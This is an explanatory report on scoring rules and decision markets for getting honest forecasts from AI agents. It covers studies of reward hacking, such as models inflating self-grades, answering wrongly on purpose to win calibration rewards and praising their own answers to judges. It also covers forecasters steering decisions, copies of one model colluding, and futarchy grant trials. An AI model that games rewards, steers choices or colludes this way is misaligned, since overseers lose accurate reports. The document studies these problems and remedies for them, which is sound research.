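Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 bought the query more than half the time at every share and cost tested. Fable bought it in 97.9% of the decisions where buying left it worse off. All five models identified the better-paying choice at least 99.7% of the time, so misunderstanding does not explain Fable's purchases. In its visible reasoning, Fable sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

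Fable bought far fewer queries in the full game, where the other agent was also a model. It bought 55.6% of queries when they were free and 5.6% at a cost of 0.15, and the team never succeeded. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that ignores its own payoff in one test will ignore it in a different setup.

#### Success without the check

Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions after seeing their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Muse had learned to avoid the option with the highest visible value, which was always the unsafe one in the original game, and take the next best.

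When Malenfant broke that pattern, the rewritten instructions succeeded only 12.5% of the time. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, they never succeeded. Muse's original instructions succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in the same two tests.

A coordinator that scores agents only on results would have preferred those with rewritten instructions until conditions changed. Combining several of their reports, for example by taking the median, would not have helped, because all three sets of rewritten instructions relied on the same shortcut and the reports would have agreed on a wrong answer.

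Malenfant's remedy was to train on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that an agent cannot solve them all by following a visible pattern. An agent earned credit for a query only if the query improved the result in every version. With instructions written this way, Muse made every query and succeeded every time under all three patterns. An operator could use similar cases to audit whether agents' reports depend on the evidence they were supposed to check.

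### When copies of one model add something

Many systems combine several copies of a single model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when this can produce an output that no single prompt could. In the paper's setup, each copy maximises the reward it is given, so no copy misreports. The difficulty is that the designer can reward only broad features of the output.

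Suppose a designer wants a reading list split evenly between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but can reward only "computer science theory" and "economics". A paper on mechanism design counts 0.6 towards each. A list of only these papers scores 0.6 on both features, while the list the designer wants scores 0.5 on both. A single copy rewarded for both features therefore fills the list with mechanism design. The designer can instead use two copies, reward each for a different feature, and merge their lists.

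The researchers tried this with GPT-4o-mini. The merged list had 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest list they could get from one prompt using the broad topics had 74% complexity theory and 0% macroeconomics. A single prompt that named the two narrow topics produced an even split, so the model could produce the mix, and the obstacle was the wording available to the designer.

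They proved that combining outputs can help in only three ways:

- It can produce something that no copy could produce alone. If each copy adds different false references to the same good ones, keeping only the references they share removes the false ones.
- It can bring together qualities that a single reward would not produce at once, as in the reading list.
- It can undo a side effect of the models' limits. Those limits sometimes make a mixed output easy to obtain when the designer wants just one of its ingredients, and keeping what two mixed outputs share can isolate that ingredient.

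If none of these applies, combining adds nothing, regardless of how good the prompts are. Keeping only what the copies share also doesn't help when the models can produce anything.

The theorem gives a reason not to treat confidence reports from copies as independent. Averaging the reports can reduce random variation between them, which the theorem's model leaves out, but it cannot reduce an exaggeration that all the copies share.

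### Incentives learned in training

Zhou and colleagues' agents learned their payoffs from a prompt, which an operator can change. But a habit that a model picks up through reinforcement learning can persist in conversations that never mention a reward, and the model can follow it without calculating anything.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to complete tasks and grade their own answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward. On news summaries, the grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and 0.55 when they did not.

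The gap between those figures shows how much the incentive added. The 0.55 is harder to interpret as overconfidence, because the outside measure counted words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can score poorly on that measure. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, where an answer was clearly right or wrong.

Rewarding accurate confidence can also backfire in training, because the model controls its answer as well as its report. It can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the agents' documents first. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, let small models choose both the answer and the confidence. When they rewarded Qwen 2.5 (3B) by the Brier score alone, its accuracy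 fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions.

The obvious repair is to reward correct answers too. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty has weight *w*. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and reports it honestly expects

*p* − *wp*(1 − *p*)

With *w* = 1 this equals *p*², so a better answer always earns more. With *w* = 2 it equals *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below ½. The model then does better by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0.

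Tan and colleagues saw this happen on reading questions from which they had removed some of the sources. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 9.6% after training with *w* = 2, compared with 20.3% with *w* = 1 and 21.0% when they rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding only correct answers made models overconfident, while *w* = 1 gave well-calibrated confidence on a set of mathematics problems. A developer who increases the weight on accuracy to outweigh an agent's stake, as the reserve report may require, should therefore check that the agent cannot gain by failing predictably.

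Models can also learn to praise their own answers when another model judges them. According to *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against a list of written criteria increasingly claimed that its answers met them, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge biased towards answers that praised themselves. The models learned to include such praise and got worse at the kind of task they had trained on.

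A prompt experiment can miss inflation of this kind. Zhou and colleagues took each model's initial confidence as its belief and measured how much its reported confidence rose from its answer to a neutral question. If training has already taught a model to overstate its confidence, both figures include the overstatement, and a payment that brings reports back to the initial confidence does not remove it. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affected its reward. Their experiments, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, did not test this.

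## Why would a forecaster who wants only accuracy steer the decision?

The deductions, raised bars and audits described above deal with reporters who want something besides a good accuracy score. But when the company can score only the forecasts about the repair it runs, even an agent that cares only about its score has a reason to influence which repair the company chooses.

### Predictable outcomes score better

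If an agent believes a repair has a chance *q* of working and reports *r*, its expected Brier penalty is

(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second measures how unpredictable the repair is, and it applies even to an honest agent. It is 0.25 for a repair with an even chance of success and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance of failing. The agent can reduce this term by steering the coordinator towards a predictable repair, and it is not penalised for a false forecast about a repair that never runs.

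Othman and Sandholm gave the standard example in 2010, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) retells it. An expert knows that action 1 has a 0.5 chance of succeeding and action 2 has a 0.25 chance. The decision maker takes the action with the higher reported chance and pays the expert according to the logarithmic score.

| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected score |
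|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so the expert gains 0.131 by understating action 1, which halves the decision maker's chance of success. The same lie also improves the expert's expected Brier score from 0.75 to 0.81.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no other score of this kind solves the problem. Their theorem covers a single forecaster, a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, and symmetric scores, which would work the same way if success and failure swapped names. No such score can both ensure that the decision maker takes the truly best action and strictly reward an honest forecast for it. To see why, suppose there are two outcomes. Under any symmetric, strictly proper score, an honest forecaster expects the lowest score when an action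 has an even chance of success, and the expected score rises equally as the chance moves in either direction. The forecaster therefore expects a higher score from an action that will probably fail than from one with an even chance of success.

A forecaster may also prefer an action because it knows something about that action that others don't. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers with a decision market, a set of markets in conditional forecasts whose prices guide the choice. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays for improvements to its forecasts, so the expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can get A hired by raising A's figure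 to 70% and pushing B's below that.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Asking for a separate forecast for each action solves a different problem, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be correct for these patients, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the true chance to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

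A forecast of exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care, has the best expected score. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. A forecast just above 70% triggers care that saves many of these patients, but its expected penalty is about 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41.

The unit can instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one without extra care and one with it. Forecasts of 90% and 20% are then both correct whatever the unit does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when correct forecasts like these are possible. If we know only which quantities can affect which others, a correct forecast is sure to exist exactly when its conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how lunch would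 be at each nearby restaurant. A pessimistic forecast could still lead the diner to order a cheaper dish, so the diner would need to ask about each dish.

Conditional forecasts bring back the incentive to steer. If the forecaster in the hospital reports honestly, the unit gives extra care, and the expected penalty is 0.16. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit withholds it, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scores generally fail to produce correct forecasts in such settings, even when correct forecasts exist.

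An AI model could learn to steer without its developer intending it. Hudson lists four ways this could happen:

- The model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score.
- Developers or market competition favour whichever models score best.
- A model trained on historical data, where its forecasts could change nothing, keeps pursuing accuracy after people start acting on them.
- Developers build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment of their weights.

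### Choosing at random and scaling up the score

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by giving every action some chance of being taken. The decision maker takes action *a* with probability *d*ₐ, which can depend on the forecasts, and divides the forecaster's score by that probability:

payment = score of the forecast for *a* / *d*ₐ

For each action *a*, the forecaster has a chance *d*ₐ of receiving a score multiplied by 1/*d*ₐ, so the two factors cancel. Its expected payment is the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, as though the decision maker had tried every one. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by steering the choice, and any false forecast lowers its expected payment.

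Suppose the decision maker in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest expert expects a total score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers this to −1.479, whichever action the report favours. Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities of the actions being taken. They only need to trust that every action has some chance, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets*.

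To get honest forecasts this way, the decision maker must sometimes choose the worse action. Doing so 10% of the time lowers the chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Reducing that to 1% of the time recovers most of the loss, but the decision maker must then multiply the score by 100 whenever the unlikely action is taken. If the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to how large the score might have to be.

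A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action, equal to the largest unscaled payment that action could require divided by the budget. If that payment is $20 for each of three repairs and the budget is $1,000, each repair needs at least a 2% chance of being chosen, so the coordinator can give its favourite up to 96%.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the decision maker can strictly reward honesty about all the actions only if every action has some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them strictly prefer to tell the truth.

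Forecasters may doubt that the decision maker will take an action that looks bad. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to occasionally hire the slower developer is not credible. The hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it expects to save a patient. Hudson adds that training a model with this method requires very large amounts of data when the probabilities are very small.

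### Giving the forecaster a share of the result

A consultant who owns part of a company has a reason to recommend what is best for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, build on this idea. The expert recommends an action and reports its expected utility *r*, meaning the average value of its outcome to the decision maker. The decision maker follows the recommendation and observes the actual utility *u*. When expected utilities are positive, one payment that works is

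payment = *ru* − *r*²/2

This is like letting the expert buy *r* shares in the project, each of which pays *u*, for a total price of *r*²/2. Each additional share costs more, so the expert stops buying when the price of another share equals what the expert thinks it is worth. The number of shares bought therefore reveals the expert's estimate.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an honest expert in Othman and Sandholm's example recommends action 1, reports 0.5, and expects a payment of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125. Recommending action 2 and reporting 0.25 would earn only about 0.031 on average. This payment scheme gives exactly half the reward that Tan and colleagues used with *w* = 1, which was one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. Othman and Sandholm's theorem does not rule out the scheme, because it isn't symmetric: success is worth more to the expert than failure.

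Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a payment always encourages the best recommendation, it cannot strictly reward honesty about any part of the outcome forecast except expected utility. Suppose a successful repair is worth 1, a harmless failure 0, and a loss of data −5. If an expert believes a repair has a 75% chance of success, a 20% chance of harmless failure and a 5% chance of losing data, its expected utility is 0.5. A repair that succeeds half the time and never loses data has the same expected utility, so under such a payment the expert has no financial reason to tell the coordinator which kind of repair this is. Adding a Brier payment for the full forecast would reward the expert for recommending repairs with predictable outcomes.

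A decision maker who consults several experts generally cannot let any of them profit when the project does badly, so they cannot be allowed to bet against it. Payments also cannot simply track how much an expert's report changed the decision maker's mind, as they do in ordinary prediction markets. An expert whose information turns out to be worthless may still earn money.

The decision maker also has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of aligning AI. Rewarding forecasters by results can fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker values or its ability to report that value. An AI forecaster with a share in reported success would gain from an action that made the reported results better than the actual ones.

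### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, let the decision maker always take the action that looks best. In their main design, the decision maker has a private signal about one of the actions, such as the result of a quick test. The agents forecast that signal, and the decision maker scores them against it. Because the scores do not depend on which action the decision maker takes, the agents gain nothing by steering the decision.

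Suppose the quick test gives the right answer two thirds of the time, whether or not the repair would work. An agent that believes the repair has a chance *q* of working should forecast a positive test with probability

(2/3)*q* + (1/3)(1 − *q*) = 1/3 + *q*/3

A belief of 0.8 becomes a forecast of 0.6, and the coordinator can reverse the calculation to recover 0.8. But the noise in the test weakens the incentive to be honest. Misstating a belief by 0.3 moves the forecast by only 0.1, so it raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.01 instead of 0.09. The company would have to pay nine times as much to restore the original incentive.

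Wang and Pfeiffer simulated three agents and a decision maker who chose between two actions, with signals that were right two thirds of the time. The agents took turns revising a shared forecast and learned from their scores. After about five million steps, the decision maker chose as well as a Bayesian calculation using everyone's signals.

A decision maker without a signal can give one agent a share of the profits to act as an adviser and supply its signal, then score the other agents against that signal. It can also obtain a signal from two agents by comparing their answers, a method called peer prediction. In both cases, the agents who supply the signal must not collude with those who forecast it.

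*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows more generally that proper scoring still gives an adviser an incentive to report honestly if the report cannot change the distribution of whatever the decision maker checks it against. A signal fixed before the report meets this condition, and so does a test of every repair on a copy of the database.

The signal must also reflect what the agents know. If the quick test checks only whether the standby copy starts, an agent earns nothing for warning that the copy is missing yesterday's data.

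### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy uses the outcome of the chosen action, but subtracts one forecaster's score from another's. With two forecasters and the Brier score, forecaster 1 receives

(*r*₂ − *y*)² − (*r*₁ − *y*)²

and forecaster 2 receives the opposite amount. On average, forecaster 1 receives (*r*₂ − *q*)² − (*r*₁ − *q*)². The unpredictability term *q*(1 − *q*) affects both forecasters equally, so it cancels, and neither gains from steering towards a predictable action. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. Unlike a contest in which only the best forecaster wins, this payment depends on the size of the margin.

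Hudson proved that this works when there are at least two forecasters and all of them know the true chances. The decision maker looks only at the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action whose forecast is best. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it.

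With two forecasters, the argument goes as follows:

1. In equilibrium, both expect a score of zero. Their scores add up to zero, and a forecaster that expected less could copy its rival's forecasts and get exactly zero.
2. Suppose a forecaster exaggerates an action so much that it looks better than the truly best one, and the decision maker takes an exaggerated action. The rival can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because only the most favourable forecast counts. It then expects a positive score, which contradicts step 1.
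3. Suppose a forecaster understates the best action. The rival can report the truth about it, which gets it chosen, and again expects a positive score.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, both forecasters might report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, and each would then expect to win nothing. If one corrects its forecast for action 1 to 0.5, the decision maker takes action 1, and that forecaster expects to win (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Self-interested rivals therefore cannot keep up the same false report.

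Hudson also proved that only zero-sum scores of this form can achieve this result symmetrically for every set of preferences, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Forecasters still have limited incentive to be accurate about actions the decision maker does not take. Suppose the best repair has a 50% chance of working and the rollback 40%, but one forecaster reports 0.1 for the rollback. Its rival can report 0.51, get the rollback chosen, and expect to win 0.3² − 0.11² = 0.078, the difference between the squared errors in their reports. This makes large lies risky, though small ones may still be safe.

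A decision maker who wants strict incentives for accuracy about several actions can choose among them at random. With competing forecasters, it can limit the random choice to actions it would be willing to take, whereas Chen and colleagues' method requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. Hudson shows that the decision maker can find the best action in a long list by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 actions.

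#### Why averaging can fail

The coordinator in the database example averages five reports instead of taking the most favourable one. Hudson proved that averaging works with two forecasters, but the proof does not extend to three or more, because one honest forecaster may be unable to change the decision.

Suppose the standby has a 50% chance of working and the rollback 25%, but all five agents report 0 for the standby and 0.25 for the rollback. The coordinator runs the rollback. The most one agent could do to change this is report 1 for the standby and 0 for the rollback, which would bring both averages to 0.2 and produce a tie. But a report of 1 for the standby is as far from the truth as the others' reports of 0, so the agent would gain nothing, and all five keep misreporting the standby's chance.

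A group of agents could break this equilibrium together. The preprint version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), proved that averaging works with any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate their changes whenever that benefits them. The coordinator can also pick one agent at random and run the repair that agent rates highest. An honest agent then has a one-in-five chance of getting the standby run and winning its margin over the others. If the agents share the same knowledge, ignoring four of them loses no information.

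#### Training forecasters against themselves

Hudson tested the idea using small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate, randomly generated network set the true chances of each outcome. A simulated decision maker was more likely to take actions that the forecasts made look more valuable.

Hudson deliberately gave the models an incentive to steer the decision by letting training take account of how each forecast affected it. With an ordinary accuracy score, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by steering the decision maker away from that action, so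 it had less incentive to correct the forecast.

Hudson trained other models to compete with themselves. In one version, each model competed against an identical copy. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. Both versions became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to steer. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as training without an incentive to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster than training without the incentive and gave the decision maker better results. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added forecasters. The experiments show that the scoring rule can remove steering in a simple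 setting, but not that it would work on language models forecasting real events.

#### Private knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the truth. If one forecaster knows something the others don't, the incentive that Chen and colleagues found in the hiring example can return. Suppose two forecasters both know that the standby has a 60% chance of working. Only the first knows that the rollback has a 50% chance, while the second believes and reports 20%. If both are honest, the coordinator runs the standby, and neither wins anything. If the first instead reports 61% for the rollback, the coordinator runs the rollback, and the first forecaster expects to win 0.3² − 0.11² = 0.078. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and notes that the slightly different forecasts in the experiments did not lead to dishonesty.

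Collusion could defeat the method even when the forecasters know the same things. They cannot both improve their scores, because the scores add up to zero. But if both want the rollback to run, each can report 0.6 for it instead of the true 0.25 and still score zero. Under an ordinary Brier score, that lie would worsen each forecaster's score by 0.12. Either forecaster could gain 0.12 by reporting the true probability while the other lies, so the agreement depends on trust. Copies of one model may trust each other more easily than unrelated forecasters would, since they tend to make the same choices.

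*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (November 2026), a follow-up, applies joint scoring to the question of which outcomes are worth forecasting. It includes a design in which a single AI can play every role without an incentive to collude. On each turn, the AI sees a list of possible outcomes and proposes a new one. It might split "the repair works" into repairs that keep all the data and repairs that lose some. If the finer list changes the decision by more than a set amount, the AI earns a bonus for that turn, and its score for the previous turn falls by the same amount. Because each turn is scored separately and the AI sees only the latest list, it gains by exposing what the previous turn left out.

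#### Two trials in place of two forecasters

With a single forecaster, there is no rival to collude with. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring it by an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the true probability. For instance, if the company can run the chosen repair on two similar databases, with independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂, it can charge the agent

(*r* − *y*₁)(*r* − *y*₂)

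The average charge is now (*r* − *q*)² and no longer includes the unpredictability term. An honest agent expects a charge of zero whichever repair the company runs, so it gains nothing by steering the decision.

The company must be able to repeat the action under the same conditions, which a hospital cannot do with one patient. The agent also has no rival that could expose a lie about a repair the company never runs. If the agent has even a tiny stake in the rollback, it can understate the standby's chances, report honestly on the rollback, and still expect a charge of zero.

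## What happened when markets of forecasters chose which projects to fund?

Since 2025, several organisations have let markets of forecasters decide which projects to fund, including forecasters who may have wanted a particular project to win. These markets are based on futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Citizens vote on what they want and how to measure it. Traders then bet on how that measure would turn out under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast. Bets on the other policies are refunded. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces the proposal to a 1999 article on decision markets. Futarchy can also work on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy (2014) gives Hanson's example of an aid organisation that uses markets to estimate how much each proposed project would reduce deaths in a region, then picks the projects with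 the largest predicted effect.

### Optimism's grants experiment

Optimism, the organisation behind a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, tested the idea in 2025. It gave the same 22 projects to its Grants Council, a committee that normally awards its grants, and to an open market run by a company called Butter. The council and the market each had to choose five projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The grants were meant to increase deposits, the dollar value of crypto assets that users had placed with a project on the Superchain.

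Traders forecast how much each project's deposits would grow between 20 March and 12 June if it received a grant. They bought "UP" tokens if they thought the current forecast was too low and "DOWN" tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest forecasts won grants.

The forecasters traded with play money. Newcomers started with 50 tokens, and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more. Optimism promised real OP to the most successful forecasters, but nobody could lose real money. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters who made 5,898 trades. About 89% of these forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

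| Market's choice | Forecast growth in deposits | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top ten |

The five forecasts add up to about $239 million, but a commenter on Optimism's report put the actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, which had the highest forecast, ended with no deposits on the Superchain. Only deposits in Rocket Pool itself counted, and Optimism thinks people confused these with wider use of the token Rocket Pool issues.

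### Did the market choose better than the council?

The market only had to rank the projects correctly to choose five, and overestimating every project equally would not change the ranking. Deposits in the market's five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's original top five. Two projects were on both lists, so the difference comes from the other three on each list.

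Most of the market's advantage comes from Balancer & Beets, which the council ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. With so few projects, one more point from the council could have removed most of that advantage. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst among those chosen by either method.

The council's choices may also have been a weak benchmark for the market. The commenter, who wrote as a participant in the council's vote, said its members had received little more than a list of names and some had left voting slots blank. They suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to follow its usual process and left the details to the council.

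Neither comparison shows that the grants caused the growth. In a later comment on Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, analysts compared projects just above and just below the cutoff. The projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201, but only the fifth won a grant from the market. Grants seemed to increase deposits, but once the analysts allowed for each project's earlier trend, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

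The question traders were asked made this more likely. They forecast how much a project would grow if it received a grant, not how much the grant would add to its growth, so a project that was already growing quickly could win without needing the money.

The gap between fifth and sixth was also small enough that a trader who supported the sixth project could have won it a grant by misreporting their forecast slightly. A price of 0.412 corresponded to a forecast of $41.2 million, so the gap was only about $36,000 of forecast growth.

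### Why were the forecasts so high?

Forecasts were too high for all the projects, and some traders may have inflated them to win grants. Project teams had an obvious reason to do this, and false bets cost them only play money. But several other explanations could account for the high forecasts.

The first explanation is that the play-money design did not punish wrong bets. This could have let errors survive, but it does not explain why they were all in the same direction. Prediction markets also do not always need real money. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, says that an experiment more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that they do. But ordinary prediction markets do not award grants, so their traders have less to gain from a false price.

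The starting point may also have kept the forecasts high. Optimism mentions the initial liquidity, a stock of 50 million play tokens that let people trade, as a possible anchor. The prices fit this explanation. If a price of 0.412 meant $41.2 million, the scale apparently ran from zero to $100 million, with a midpoint of $50 million. The ten highest forecasts all lay between $37 million and $59 million. Traders who did not know what to expect may have left the forecasts near the middle, which was far too high for most projects.

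Changes in token prices are a less convincing explanation. When a token's price rises, the dollar value of deposits rises even if nobody deposits more. The commenter suspected that this accounted for some of the $31 million, and noted that the dollar had fallen by about 10% against the euro. But if rising prices produced some of the recorded growth, the forecasts were even further from the growth in new deposits.

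Choosing the five highest of 22 noisy forecasts would also lead to disappointment, like the coordinator's choice of the repair with the highest estimate. That can explain why the chosen projects were overrated, but not why the rest were too.

A trader who wanted one project to win could raise its forecast or lower its rivals' forecasts. If all the traders with a stake in a project had done both, some forecasts should have been too low. If they had only bought UP tokens for their own projects, every forecast could have risen. The starting price could also have raised the forecasts, and the published totals are not enough to tell which cause was responsible. A second market on the same projects, whose prices did not affect funding, would have been a better test.

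### Markets with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which funds projects connected with the Uniswap crypto exchange, ran a follow-up with real money in July 2025. Four lending projects competed for $100,000. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) stated that the project with the highest forecast deposits would win. But *Case Study* (Geer, 2025) described a better rule, under which the project with the largest gap between its forecasts with and without the grant won.

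Over five days, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000. Morpho received the grant, and its deposits averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, 11.8% more than the market's forecast of about $185 million.

That looks much more accurate than Optimism's market, but Uniswap's traders forecast the total amount on deposit, while Optimism's traders forecast how much it would grow. If Morpho had started with $150 million, for example, the same forecast would have implied growth of $35 million, compared with actual growth of $57 million. We also can't tell from one successful forecast whether real money made traders more honest.

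Geer reported that insiders had more influence than expected. People connected with a project may know more about its prospects, but they also gain if it wins, and some may be able to make their forecasts come true by bringing in deposits. The foundation had planned a second market in August for two grants of $400,000 each. Geer's account, published in September, covers only the first market and lists limiting insider influence as one of the next steps. By then, the Uniswap Foundation (2025) had committed $250,000 to Butter for the project, more than the market had awarded.

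*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that manipulation can distort market prices for a long time, especially when few people trade. In the paper's own experiment, agents put 75% of their wealth into markets that would soon pay out, but only 17% into long-running markets that paid no interest. A market on the distant effects of a policy may therefore attract too little money to correct a false price.

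Real-money decision markets have spread mainly among decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds through software and members' votes. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have used markets run by MetaDAO. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets governed a total of $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. Galaxy is a crypto investment firm, and its figure measures how widely these markets are used, not the quality of the resulting decisions.

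There is little evidence on whether the markets chose well. In *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), Weidener and Shilina compared past decisions by VitaDAO, which funds biomedical research, with those futarchy would have favoured, and found complete agreement. But they ran no live markets, and they estimated the outcomes themselves, already knowing how VitaDAO's members had voted.

### When honest prices mislead

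A decision market can give bad advice even if no trader has a stake in the decision. Its prices estimate what tends to happen when an organisation takes a decision, but the organisation needs to know what the decision would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, describes an imaginary election in which the risk of a nuclear attack is 2/7 whoever becomes president. Traders would still forecast different risks for the two candidates, because each would win in different circumstances.

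The blogger Dynomight later illustrated the problem with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. A contract on either coin pays $1 if the organisers flip that coin and it lands heads. One day before trading ends, the organisers reveal which side coin B always lands on. When trading ends, they flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

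Before that day, a contract on coin B is worth buying at any price below $1. If the coin always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the organisers will flip the coin and the buyer will receive $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. A contract on coin B should therefore cost more than one on coin A, although coin B is less likely to land heads. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

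The high price does no harm in this version, because traders learn the truth before the organisers choose. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which trading may end first. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organisers reveal coin B's type. If *p* is the price of coin B, a buyer breaks even when

½ × (0.59 − *p*) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − *p*) = 0

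The first term applies when the market closes first and the organisers flip coin B. The second applies when they reveal coin B's type first, and the buyer either wins $1 or gets a refund. Solving the equation puts coin B's price at about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A. If the market closes first, the organisers therefore flip the worse coin, which lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. The error could be much larger, because even if coin B had only a 45% chance of being the heads kind, its price would be about 62 cents, still higher than coin A's.

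#### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that these prices are misleading but argues that organisations can avoid the problem. It arises only when traders set prices, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. Hanson suggests three main remedies:

- People who know what the decision makers know should be allowed to trade, so that their information reaches the price first.
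- The organisation should announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand. If it does not know when it will decide, it can hold a new market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option.
- It should sometimes decide at random, as Chen and colleagues' method also requires.

The first remedy conflicts with Uniswap's experience, because the people with the best information may also have the largest stakes. In another Manifold market, traders used prices to choose their moves in rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles was an insider who had already committed to a move and could bet in the market until 12 hours before each round ended. The traders won four rounds to three, which is too close to tell whether the market did better than chance.

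*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market has accepted. Cancelling a change that looks good should usually do less harm than making one that looks bad. But if the market accepts half of all proposals, these random rejections make up less than 5% of all rejections, so the market price conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect proposals that traders disliked.

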